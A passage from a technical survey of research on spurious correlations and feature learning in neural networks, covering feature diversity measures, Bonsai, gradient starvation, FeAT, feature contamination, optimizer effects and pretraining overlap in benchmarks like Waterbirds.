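Real pretraining breaks the first assumption, since ImageNet photographs and birds pasted onto forests come from different distributions. Even if each ImageNet class is treated as a source task, ν can't be computed, because nobody knows the true representation or its heads. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a network might still learn the bird feature when ν is zero, for instance because its architecture makes birds easy to represent. The theorem supports the claim about training data because it concerns the diversity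 of tasks. It doesn't show that repeated runs matter, since one run is enough if the tasks are diverse and the fit is perfect. The claim about training runs therefore depends on how real optimisation departs from that ideal.

The distinction between more data and more tasks also applies to in-context learning, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) uses the same definition for this setting. With few source tasks, even unlimited data for each may do little for a new one. In the experiments, however, transfer worked with a fairly small number of source tasks, and it worked better when the new task was close to them.

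### Measuring feature diversity

The most direct test is a linear probe, a new head that researchers fit on the frozen extractor for a task the network did not train on. To test whether two networks have learned different features, they concatenate the networks' feature vectors and fit one probe to the result. If this probe outperforms the probes fit to each vector alone, each network adds useful information to the other. A longer vector also gives the probe more weights to fit, so a fair comparison needs a single network with an equally long vector.

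Another approach compares the vectors themselves, without labels. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for two networks that have processed the same examples. Let X and Y hold their vectors, with one row per example, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Reordering the entries of a vector makes no difference.

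Two networks can look similar on the training distribution even when they differ in a way that matters on other data. If each network has a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the two features. Suppose one network represents only the bird and the other only the background, and both kinds of bird are equally common. On images where the background matches the bird in 95% of cases, the correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 0.81, which looks like close agreement. On images with balanced backgrounds, CKA is 0.

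Researchers also test ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions they average. A gain from averaging is weaker evidence about core features, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show with a simple example. Two networks classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. Given a dog with brown fur standing on grass, they produce these scores:

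| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging two networks can give the right answer where both are wrong, even if neither has a core feature that the other lacks. Their spurious features point to different wrong answers, so averaging weakens the effect of each. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP, a pretrained network, with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The averaged network correctly classified many real images that both originals got wrong.

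### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In their main experiment, Zhang and Bottou deliberately kept the data the same. They trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the images. They then concatenated the networks' feature vectors and fitted linear probes for other tasks, including one on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.

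| Extractor, trained on ImageNet | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained jointly as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
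| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The wide network matches ten separate networks on ImageNet itself but is eleven points worse on iNaturalist, although it has more parameters. It is also eight points worse there than the four separate networks, whose joint vector is the same length as its own. Neither parameter count nor vector length can explain this result, so the separate runs must have learned different features from the same images.

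The network in the third row has the same architecture as the one in the fourth and differs only in that it was trained in a single run. Zhang and Bottou examined its four branches and found that it relied almost entirely on one. A linear head on that branch alone reached 74% on ImageNet, and none of the others reached 10%. Once one branch could do the task, training evidently did little to develop the rest.

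This does not happen with every training objective. Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, for example by teaching it to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. When Zhang and Bottou trained four ResNet-18s jointly in this way on CIFAR-10, a probe on CIFAR-100 reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for four separate runs and 66.2% for ten. A single run can evidently learn about as many useful features as several when its task requires them.

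Even very varied data may not make repeated runs unnecessary. Zhang and Bottou also used networks that other researchers had pretrained, without labels, on a billion Instagram images. Concatenation still improved the linear probes, so no single network had learned all the useful features, even with such broad pretraining. This test is less controlled, however, because the networks differed in size as well as in seed.

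The gains also depend on how the networks are fine-tuned on the target task. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned four concatenated networks together on iNaturalist, accuracy was 64.5%, hardly better than the 64.2% of a single fine-tuned ResNet-50. When they fine-tuned each network separately, froze all four and then fitted a joint head, accuracy was 68.4%. They suggest that a single fine-tuning run loses some of the features in a rich representation, just as a single training run fails to learn them all.

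### Discovery and synthesis

Changing the seed leaves the diversity of the features to chance. Rich Feature Construction, which Zhang and colleagues also call Bonsai, is a two-phase method designed to find new features.

1. In the first discovery round, train a network in the standard way and stop before it overfits. Divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
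2. In the next round, train a new network to minimise the loss on whichever of these two groups currently has the higher loss. Divide the examples again by its mistakes, add the new groups to the old ones, and repeat for as many rounds as desired.
3. In the synthesis phase, train one extractor with a separate linear head for each earlier network. Each head must reproduce the predictions of its network, so the extractor has to represent the features of all of them.

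The second step is group DRO with groups made from earlier mistakes instead of group labels. The misclassified group consists of examples the old features handled badly, so a network that used only those features would have a high loss there. If the new network's worst-group loss is lower than any head on the old features could achieve, the network must have learned useful new features.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, so it predicts the label better than shape does. In the test set, colour matches the label only 10% of the time. A network trained the standard way scored 27.3%, while one trained on digits without the colour cue scored 72.1%.

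They then applied six methods meant to keep a network from relying on such cues. Five compare the two training sets to find a relation to the label that holds in both, while the sixth needs only one training set. The methods scored 43.9% to 54.0% starting from random weights, 50.7% to 69.3% after a period of standard training, and 68.4% to 70.4% with a head on frozen Bonsai features. All these scores are optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using test results.

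Rich features make a good head possible, but standard training may not find it. An ordinary head on the same frozen Bonsai features scored only 35.6%. It still relied on colour, even though the other methods showed that the features also captured the digit's shape.

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. It consists of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital not in the training data. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs, each with an ordinary classifier trained only on the original hospitals. The last row comes from Zhang and Bottou's later work.

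| Extractor | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One standard run | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| Bonsai, two discovery rounds | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Bonsai, three discovery rounds | 72.9% | 5.3 |
| Twenty standard runs, concatenated | 76.5% | 0.5 |

Two rounds scored nearly twelve points higher than one. The second-round network alone scored 73.2%, so the combined features were more useful than those of either round. A third round lowered the score, so diversity evidently helps only if the added features are good. The third-round network scored only 61.8% alone, and the synthesis phase had to fit its weaker features into an extractor of the same size.

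Zhang and colleagues take the low accuracy of heads on frozen standard features as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues, who had suggested that standard training may already learn enough. But Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their head to images from the new domain, while Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs only to images from the training hospitals. The Camelyon17 results show that a richer extractor makes it easier to find a good head without data from the new hospital. They do not show whether the standard extractor lacked the core features or its head weighted them badly. The gain from twenty runs could also come partly from the dilution that Lin and colleagues describe.

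If the first network makes no mistakes, even on held-out data, Bonsai's next discovery round has no second group to learn from. Zhang and colleagues see no need for another round in that case, because the features already predict perfectly in every training set. But a network that relies on a spurious feature would also make no mistakes if that feature always agreed with the label in those sets, and Bonsai would stop before finding the core feature.

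### Ensembles trained to be dissimilar

Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), begins with a task of this kind. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a car or a truck. Either half alone predicts the label perfectly, but ordinary networks use only the digit.

Yunis trained a small network and extracted the three strongest directions from its weight matrices, assuming that these carry its main features. He then trained a new network that could not use these directions, and repeated the process for up to fifty rounds. In the early rounds, swapping cars for trucks in the test images hardly changed the predictions. In late rounds, the same swap caused errors on more than 60% of the images, so by then the networks relied on the vehicle.

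The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes at low resolution and fitted linear probes for CIFAR-100. He compared a network four times as wide as the original with ensembles that concatenated the vectors of ten networks of the original width.

| Extractor | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 25.1% |
| Ten networks with different seeds | 29.8% |
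| Ten networks with forbidden directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks trained for low CKA | 35.7% |

Forbidding directions gave little or no gain over using different seeds. Networks within each ensemble were about as similar by CKA in both cases, and Yunis suspects that the new networks had found the same features again in a different arrangement. He therefore changed the training objective so that it penalized each network's CKA with an earlier network, averaged over several layers, with the earlier network chosen at random at each step. This raised accuracy by six points over random seeds.

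The comparison with the wide network is less controlled than Zhang and Bottou's, because ten concatenated vectors are longer than one vector of four times the normal length. The three ensembles have vectors of equal length, so length can't explain the gain from the penalty. All four accuracies are low compared with the 73.2% that Zhang and Bottou's single ResNet-50, trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, reached on CIFAR-100. That network also had a larger architecture and used higher-resolution images, but much of the difference probably comes from the variety of its training data. Penalising similarity may help most when the training data are this narrow.

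In language modelling, Yunis found that separate runs helped but the CKA penalty did not. He trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. An ensemble of six did better on Wikipedia than one network three times as wide, though he gives no figure for the wider network there. The ensemble did slightly worse on stories like those in training. Its average loss was 7.68 with different seeds and 7.69 with the CKA penalty (lower is better). Penalizing similar predictions and giving extra weight to the errors of earlier networks gave losses between 7.65 and 7.69, also no clear improvement.

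Yunis explains the failure using gradients, which measure how the prediction loss would change if the vectors changed. The penalty made the language models' vectors dissimilar, but their gradients stayed as similar as before. The networks had apparently rearranged their vectors without learning to predict differently, so low CKA was not a sign of new features. On images, the penalty changed the gradients too.

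The language experiment also differs from the image one in that it averages the networks' predictions instead of fitting a probe to the new text, so it could miss useful features that the networks contain but do not use for prediction. All the models also did poorly on Wikipedia. A loss of 7.68, if measured in natural logarithms as usual, corresponds to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step, so a difference in features would be hard to detect.

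## The view that training leaves needed features out

Repeated training runs can add features only if a single run leaves some out. The third view tries to explain why a run would leave out a feature that is present in every training image and predicts the label. Its central mechanism is gradient starvation, in which learning an easy feature leaves too little training signal for the network to learn others.

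### How an easy feature starves the others

The margin m of an example is its score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), the strength of an example's pull on the weights is proportional to

1/(1 + e^m)

At margin 0, roughly where training begins, this factor is 0.5. At margin 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The factor is the same whichever feature produced the margin. If the background alone has brought an image to margin 5, that image contributes almost nothing further to learning the bird.

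Suppose a network on the toy version of Waterbirds has so far learned only the background, to which it gives a weight of 5. The bird always agrees with the label, so every image still pushes the weight of the bird upwards, but by very different amounts:

| Images | Share of the data | Margin | Gradient factor | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, at 95% correlation | 95% | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.006 |
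| Minority, at 95% correlation | 5% | −5 | 0.9933 | 0.050 |
| All images, at 100% correlation | 100% | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.007 |

At 95% correlation, the 5% of images that break the correlation supply almost 90% of the training pressure to learn the bird's features. At 100% correlation there are no such images, and the pressure is about an eighth as strong.

The minority images also pull the background's weight down. If the network could use only the background, that weight would settle at about 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19), where the pulls of the two groups cancel, and the push towards the bird would then be 0.095. At 100% correlation there are no minority images, so the background's weight keeps growing and the push towards the bird keeps shrinking. This is why correlations of 95% and 100% can lead to quite different networks.

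However, the minority images help only while the network misclassifies them. A large network can memorise them, as the max-margin head did with its private entries. Once it has memorised each of them to a margin of 5, together they contribute only 0.0003, and the gradient towards the bird feature is as weak as if the correlation had been perfect.

All of this assumes that the network learns the background first. In the toy example it would not. At the start every image has the same gradient factor, and the minority's pull on the background cancels part of the majority's, so the bird is slightly ahead. For the background to lead, it must be the stronger feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give the condition for a very wide network as

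β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the majority's share of the data. At 95% the background needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If the condition holds, there is an early period in which the average network does worse than an even guess on every minority example and better on every majority example.

They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds, using images of landbirds on land. The network's score for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its score for the bird alone. But they don't define "strength", so nobody can check the condition on real images. Their theorem also covers only the start of training.

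### Rare features and bright dogs

Combes and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation for a slightly different situation, in which one feature is more frequent than another. In their model every example of a class has feature 1, only a fraction λ also has feature 2, and the other class has neither. Feature 2 is therefore perfect evidence of the class when it occurs. Training stops when the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under mild assumptions, the probability it then gives to an example with feature 2 alone is at most

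1/(1 + e^(−λ·log((1−δ)/δ)))

If feature 2 occurs in a tenth of the examples, the bound is 72% when training continues to 99.99% confidence and 61% when it stops at 99%. The network would still lean towards the right class, but so weakly that a conflicting feature could easily reverse its prediction.

Combes and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog and darkening every cat. The network classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, worse than guessing. They conclude that brightness starved all the other features and that the network never learned them. The experiment does not establish this, because they tested only the network's own predictions. A network that had learned whiskers and ears but gave brightness far more weight could fail in the same way. To tell the difference, they would have needed to fit a new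 head to unaltered photographs.

### A formal definition and a remedy

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) begins with a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line is just sufficient, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

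In their general definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger would lower the trained network's response to j. A feature's strength depends on the data and the network's initial weights. They prove that, under logistic loss with weight decay, starvation happens whenever two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

The proof assumes a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training, so it behaves like a linear classifier on features fixed at the start. A starved feature in this theory is therefore an available feature with too small a weight, which is the same problem the head has according to the first view. Explaining a missing feature takes a further step. The same small gradient factor multiplies the updates to every layer, so an extractor that doesn't yet detect birds would get little training signal to start doing so, while a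 pretrained extractor that already detects them would not need that signal.

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the scores themselves:

average loss + (λ/2) · Σ (score)²

The penalty raises the loss when the network is very confident. In the paper's model, each example's gradient factor then changes independently of the others, which removes the coupling that causes starvation.

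On ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time, spectral decoupling scored 68.4% and standard training scored 23.7%. Unlike invariant risk minimization, spectral decoupling doesn't need to compare the two training sets, although the researchers chose the settings for every method on test data. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned to use colour. When the researchers blanked out the digits and left only the colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both were following the colour. But the standard network was completely certain of its answers and the other was not, so the shape could change the other network's prediction when the digit was visible.

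On CelebA, a variant of the penalty with four adjustable settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. This gain can be explained without starvation in the extractor, because Kirichenko and colleagues got a higher accuracy by changing only the head. Standard training had therefore already made the core feature available on CelebA.

Starvation can also help when the strongest features hold in the test data, because ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from fitting noise. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess. Learning to follow the arrows would do no harm if the network also learned chess.

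### Why an invariance penalty cannot supply a missing feature

The first two views seem to contradict each other on whether standard training learns the core features. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) offers a model in which both are partly right. Each input contains a core feature that agrees with the label with a fixed probability, a spurious feature whose agreement varies between training sets, and a patch of random noise. The researchers train a small two-layer network on these inputs and track how strongly its weights align with each feature.

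There is a proof that standard training learns the core and spurious features at the same time. If the spurious feature agrees with the label more often on average than the core feature does, it grows faster at every step, but the core feature grows too. This would explain how a network can do badly on shifted data and still do well after its last layer is retrained.

The condition holds for ColoredMNIST, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but not for Waterbirds, where the bird is a better predictor than the background. Because both features have the same size in the model, the model would predict that the bird feature grows faster in Waterbirds, contrary to the scores that Fazla and Hashemi recorded. How easily each feature can be detected must therefore matter, as well as how often it agrees with the label.

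Chen and colleagues next study IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization. For each training set, it adds a penalty equal to the squared rate at which the loss on that set changes as all the network's scores are multiplied by a number near 1. The penalty is zero when no slight rescaling would lower the loss. A network that gives every input a score of zero also has zero penalty, because rescaling zero changes nothing. They prove that if the penalty is heavy from the start of training, the network learns neither feature.

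After enough standard training, the next step with the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one, as intended. If standard training has barely learned the core feature, however, that step weakens it further. In this model, the penalty can select among features the network already has but cannot create new ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues' finding that invariant risk minimization works better for fitting a head than for training a whole network supports the same conclusion.

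### FeAT

If later steps can only choose among existing features, the first stage of training needs to learn as many as possible. Chen and colleagues designed Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) to do this. Like Bonsai, it uses a network's mistakes to find new features, but it keeps improving one feature extractor instead of training new networks and merging them.

1. Train the network in the standard way and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
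2. Keep the extractor and attach a new head. Train both to lower the highest loss on any of the sets that still need work, namely the full training set and the sets of earlier mistakes.
3. During the same training, require each earlier head to go on working on the examples it used to classify correctly. This prevents the extractor from discarding the features that those heads use.
4. Divide the examples again and repeat until accuracy on the training data falls below a threshold. The final head is the average of all the heads.

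The stopping rule affects accuracy. On ColoredMNIST, the network's test accuracy was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three. In the third round, its accuracy on the examples it was supposed to retain also fell, from 88.1% to 43.8%.

Chen and colleagues then froze the features and fitted a head with IRMv1. The head scored 59.8% on standard features, 70.3% on Bonsai features and 70.6% on FeAT features. When they changed the data so that shape became the better predictor, the scores were 73.8%, 76.7% and 82.3%. In the first setting, an ordinary head on the FeAT features scored only 17.3%, so here too the richer features helped little without a suitable way to choose among them.

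The results on realistic data support the theory less clearly. The researchers tested each extractor both by continuing with group DRO on the training data and by applying DFR with extra data. The table shows accuracy on Camelyon17 (the tumour images from several hospitals) and worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets.

| Data set | Group DRO, standard features | Group DRO, FeAT features | DFR, standard features | DFR, FeAT features |
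|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 33.0% | 33.6% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

With DFR, FeAT's advantage nearly disappears. Even on the satellite images, which Chen and colleagues cite as a case where standard training does not learn all the useful features, the 1.5-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the standard-training result (1.9 points). So standard training had made almost as much core information linearly decodable as FeAT had. FeAT's benefit on Camelyon17 and CivilComments appears mainly when the head has to be trained on biased data. One possible reason on CivilComments is that the spurious feature was harder to decode from the FeAT vectors (79.6% against 82.2%), so a head would rely on it less.

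### Features that have nothing to do with the label

In all these accounts, the harmful feature predicts the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks also learn features unrelated to the label, which hurts their performance when those features change.

The first experiment trained student networks to reproduce the feature vectors of a pretrained teacher, such as CLIP, that copes well with new kinds of images. Each student had its teacher's architecture but started from random weights. Linear probes on the students' and teachers' vectors performed similarly on images like those in training. But on shifted versions of ImageNet, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did worse still on wildlife photographs and DomainNet.

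Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, because any such correlation in the teacher's vectors should affect both teacher and student. They also cite a finding that CLIP stays robust when researchers remove images resembling the test sets from its pretraining data. But the teacher still learned from a far more varied collection than the student. Many different networks can produce the same vectors on a narrow set of images but different vectors on other images, so the diversity view would also predict the gap.

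Their own explanation depends on the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. During training, each neuron tends to become active for one class and silent for the other. An example updates a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active for it. Suppose a background feature has an average value of 0.5 in both classes, which are equally common. If a neuron is active for every example of both classes, the upward and downward pulls on its background weight are 0.25 each and cancel. If it is active for only one class, it receives only one of these pulls, so its background weight grows even though the background is uncorrelated with the label.

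The harm comes when the background changes. Suppose a neuron's core and background inputs each contribute 0.5, for a total of 1. If the background's contribution falls to −0.5, the total is zero, so the neuron outputs zero and no longer passes on information about the core feature. For two-layer ReLU networks, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that this causes a large error on shifted data, even when training error is close to zero, the core features determine the label perfectly, and weight decay is used. They also prove that linear networks don't have this problem, because the pulls from the two classes always cancel.

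This case falls between a bad head and a missing feature. The extractor represents the core feature on familiar images but may fail to do so on unfamiliar ones. If the neurons that encode the feature don't activate on those images, a new linear head can't recover it. Waterbirds would hardly reveal the problem, since its test images have the same kinds of background as its training images.

The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. Neurons in the trained students responded much more selectively to particular classes than neurons in random networks did, and this selectivity dropped on shifted images. In another test, the researchers added red borders to small photographs regardless of label, and visualisations of the network's features showed clear changes in colour. These observations fit the theory but do not measure how much of the students' failure it explains.

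Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data makes the unrelated features linear rather than removing them, so that background and bird contribute separately to the vector and a head can weigh them independently. They report preliminary evidence for this but no proof. Kirichenko and colleagues observed that, in pretrained networks, the scores for bird and background are roughly additive on Waterbirds. This is also what we would expect if the conjecture were true, but it does not show that pretraining was the cause.

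### Optimizers that change the order of learning

If networks miss features because gradient descent learns the strongest ones first, an optimizer that learns in a different order should produce different results. Researchers can test this with Muon, an optimizer recently adopted for training some large language models. Ordinary gradient descent moves a weight matrix furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest, while Muon splits the gradient into perpendicular directions and takes an equal step in each.

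In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared the Muon optimizer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary gradient descent on small random batches. They trained on images of handwritten digits with one added pixel, so that the digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. When tested on images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the pixel had been faint in training, and a lower one if it had been bright.

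Their explanation is that a faint pixel is the weaker feature, so SGD learns the digit first, while Muon learns both. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns mainly the pixel for the same reason, and Muon does better because it still learns both. Earlier researchers had claimed that Muon handles spurious features better in general, but this evidence suggests that learning the strongest feature first is harmful only when that feature is spurious. The comparison uses each network from the point in training when it performed best on images without the pixel, and a developer without such images could not identify that point.

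Learning everything at once can have another drawback. In a second task, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats but saw only some of the pairings in training. When trained with SGD, the network learned a shared representation that also worked for the unseen pairings. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but did poorly on the unseen ones, apparently because it had memorised each training pairing separately.

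Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, ask why Muon works so well in practice if it lacks the bias towards simple solutions. They answer that noise from small batches makes its average step depend on the size of the gradient. Without noise, Muon takes a step of size 1 in a direction whether the gradient there is 0.1 or 0.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 often flips the sign of the step, so the average step is about 0.08 for a gradient of 0.1 and 0.16 for a gradient of 0.2. The average step is again roughly proportional to the gradient, so strong features come first.

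For a two-layer linear network, the growth of a feature's learned strength θ towards its full strength λ follows a simple equation in each case. With λ = 4 for a strong feature, λ = 1 for a weak one, and both starting at 0.01, the equations give these times until each feature is half learned:

| Method | Rate of growth of θ | Strong feature | Weak feature | Weak feature learned when the strong one is half learned |
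|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | θ(λ − θ) | 1.50 | 4.60 | 4% |
| Muon without noise | √θ until θ reaches λ | 2.63 | 1.21 | 100% |
| Muon with heavy noise | √θ(λ − θ) | 0.83 | 1.56 | 23% |

The units of time differ between rows, so only the order and the ratios are comparable. Noise restores the order, but with a much shorter delay than under gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz find that greater depth lengthens the delay.

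They also trained larger networks with Muon and measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network makes real use of. Smaller batches gave lower ranks. In an image network, the rank of one part of the attention mechanism rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest, but in a small language model, quadrupling the batch at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. A lower rank is consistent with learning fewer features, but rank does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. Noise is also not always enough to restore the order, since Dragutinović and colleagues also trained on random batches and still found that Muon learned both features together.

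### Large learning rates

The learning rate, the size of each training step, can affect which features a network uses even with the same optimizer. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several architectures on biased data and found that higher rates made them more robust, until training became unstable. The data included coloured digits and pairs of digits in which the brighter one was spurious. The same held for a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

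In their explanation, large steps counteract starvation. The network relies on the spurious feature early in training, and large steps make its weights and scores grow quickly, so it misclassifies minority images with high confidence. In the toy example with 5% minority images, those images account for about 18% of the total loss when the majority and minority margins are 1 and −1, and about 98% when the margins are 5 and −5. The minority images then dominate the updates and push the network away from the spurious feature. With small steps, this push never becomes strong enough, and the network can keep relying on the spurious feature while it memorises the exceptions.

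In support, Barsbey and colleagues found that the minority group's peak share of the loss during training strongly predicted accuracy on unbiased test data. They also found that neurons in the layer before the head responded more selectively to the true classes at higher learning rates, which suggests that the extractor itself had changed. But a feature can be linearly decodable from many neurons even if none of them responds to it selectively, so low selectivity after training at a low learning rate does not show that the core feature was missing. The mechanism also depends on images that the network gets wrong, so it does not help when the spurious correlation holds for every training image.

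## Whether the core features come from pretraining or from the biased data

If a new head on a Waterbirds-trained network classifies birds well, the extractor must represent the core feature. But it may have learned that feature during its ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying deep feature reweighting (DFR) to pretrained extractors before and after training them on the biased data. The score before this training measures what pretraining supplied, and the change in score afterward measures what the biased data added.

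### Before and after training on the biased data

The table gives worst-group accuracy with a new head. ConvNext Large is a bigger, newer image network than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet. BERT and DeBERTa are language networks pretrained on ordinary text.

| Data set | Extractor | Before training on the biased data | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
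| Waterbirds | ConvNext Large | 94% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, the biased data added very little. A ResNet-50 whose extractor had never trained on Waterbirds, with a head fitted to roughly 500 balanced images, came within three points of group DRO, which reached 91% with the same architecture. The ConvNext, whose extractor also had no Waterbirds training, beat group DRO. The ResNet-50 gained almost five points from training on Waterbirds, but that figure may be too high, since the same architecture averaged 91.1% after training in the researchers' own comparison of training methods.

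The score before training is also a lower limit on what pretraining supplied, because a better way of fitting the head might recover more. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, transformed the extractor's vectors so that their entries were uncorrelated and had equal variance. This raised DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without changing the extractor, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

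The results on MultiNLI are very different. It has three classes, so guessing would give about 33%, and the BERT extractors hardly do better before training on the biased data. That training roughly doubled their scores. Part of this gain may come from rearranging information the network already had. BERT's pretraining consists largely of predicting missing words, and the network may store information about a sentence in earlier layers, or in a form that a linear head on the last vector cannot use.

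On CelebA, every network improved after training on the biased data. The best network without this training, a ConvNext XLarge, reached 88.3%, and the best with it, a ConvNext Large, reached 92.2%. Because these are different networks, the difference of about four points doesn't show how much either one improved. Kirichenko and colleagues also got 88.3% from a ResNet-50 after training it on CelebA, so a large enough pretrained network can match a smaller one trained on the task.

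Every network also improved on the satellite images and the chest X-rays. The improvement was clearer than on Waterbirds, as expected, because these images are very unlike those in ImageNet.

Izmailov and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could predict the spurious feature from the vectors before and after training. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during training for many networks, even though it correlates with the label. Waterbirds and the satellite images showed no consistent trend. On MultiNLI, both the core feature and the negation word became easier to decode. Training on biased data therefore does not always strengthen the spurious feature in the extractor.

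### Overlap between the benchmark and the pretraining data

The ConvNext's 94% is less surprising given that many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, its pretraining dataset. The network had therefore already learned to recognise those birds from labelled images with all sorts of backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues point this out and conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

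The problem extends beyond Waterbirds. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), a study of strong networks that learn from weaker ones, used five pretrained image networks, including CLIP and ConvNext. It describes Waterbirds and two other common benchmarks as "relatively close to the pre-training distribution". One of the others involves predicting a person's age, with gender as the spurious feature, and the third pairs ImageNet objects with backgrounds.

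If the network already had the bird feature from pretraining, a high DFR score on Waterbirds shows mainly that training on 4,795 biased images did not erase it. The score gives little evidence about whether a network would learn such a feature from biased data.

It also weakens one of the results that seemed to favour the first view most. Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.9% by fitting a new head to a ResNet-50 trained without minority images, but the same architecture gets 88.2% with no Waterbirds training before the new head is fitted. The two heads learned from different balanced images, so the small difference means little, but pretraining alone is enough to explain the result.

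### What the spurious feature leaves unexplained

Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the biased data probably contributed more to the core features. On MultiNLI, a BERT network trained without minority groups reached 73.0% with a new head. BERT-Base reached only 37.4% before any training on MultiNLI, so training without the minority examples added about 36 points.

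One likely reason is that a network cannot reach high accuracy on MultiNLI by using the spurious feature alone. The sizes of the training groups determine the best accuracy that a rule based only on the spurious feature could reach on the training data. The last column gives the average test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard training.

| Data set | Best rule using only the spurious feature | Its accuracy | Average accuracy of a standard network |
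|---|---|---|---|
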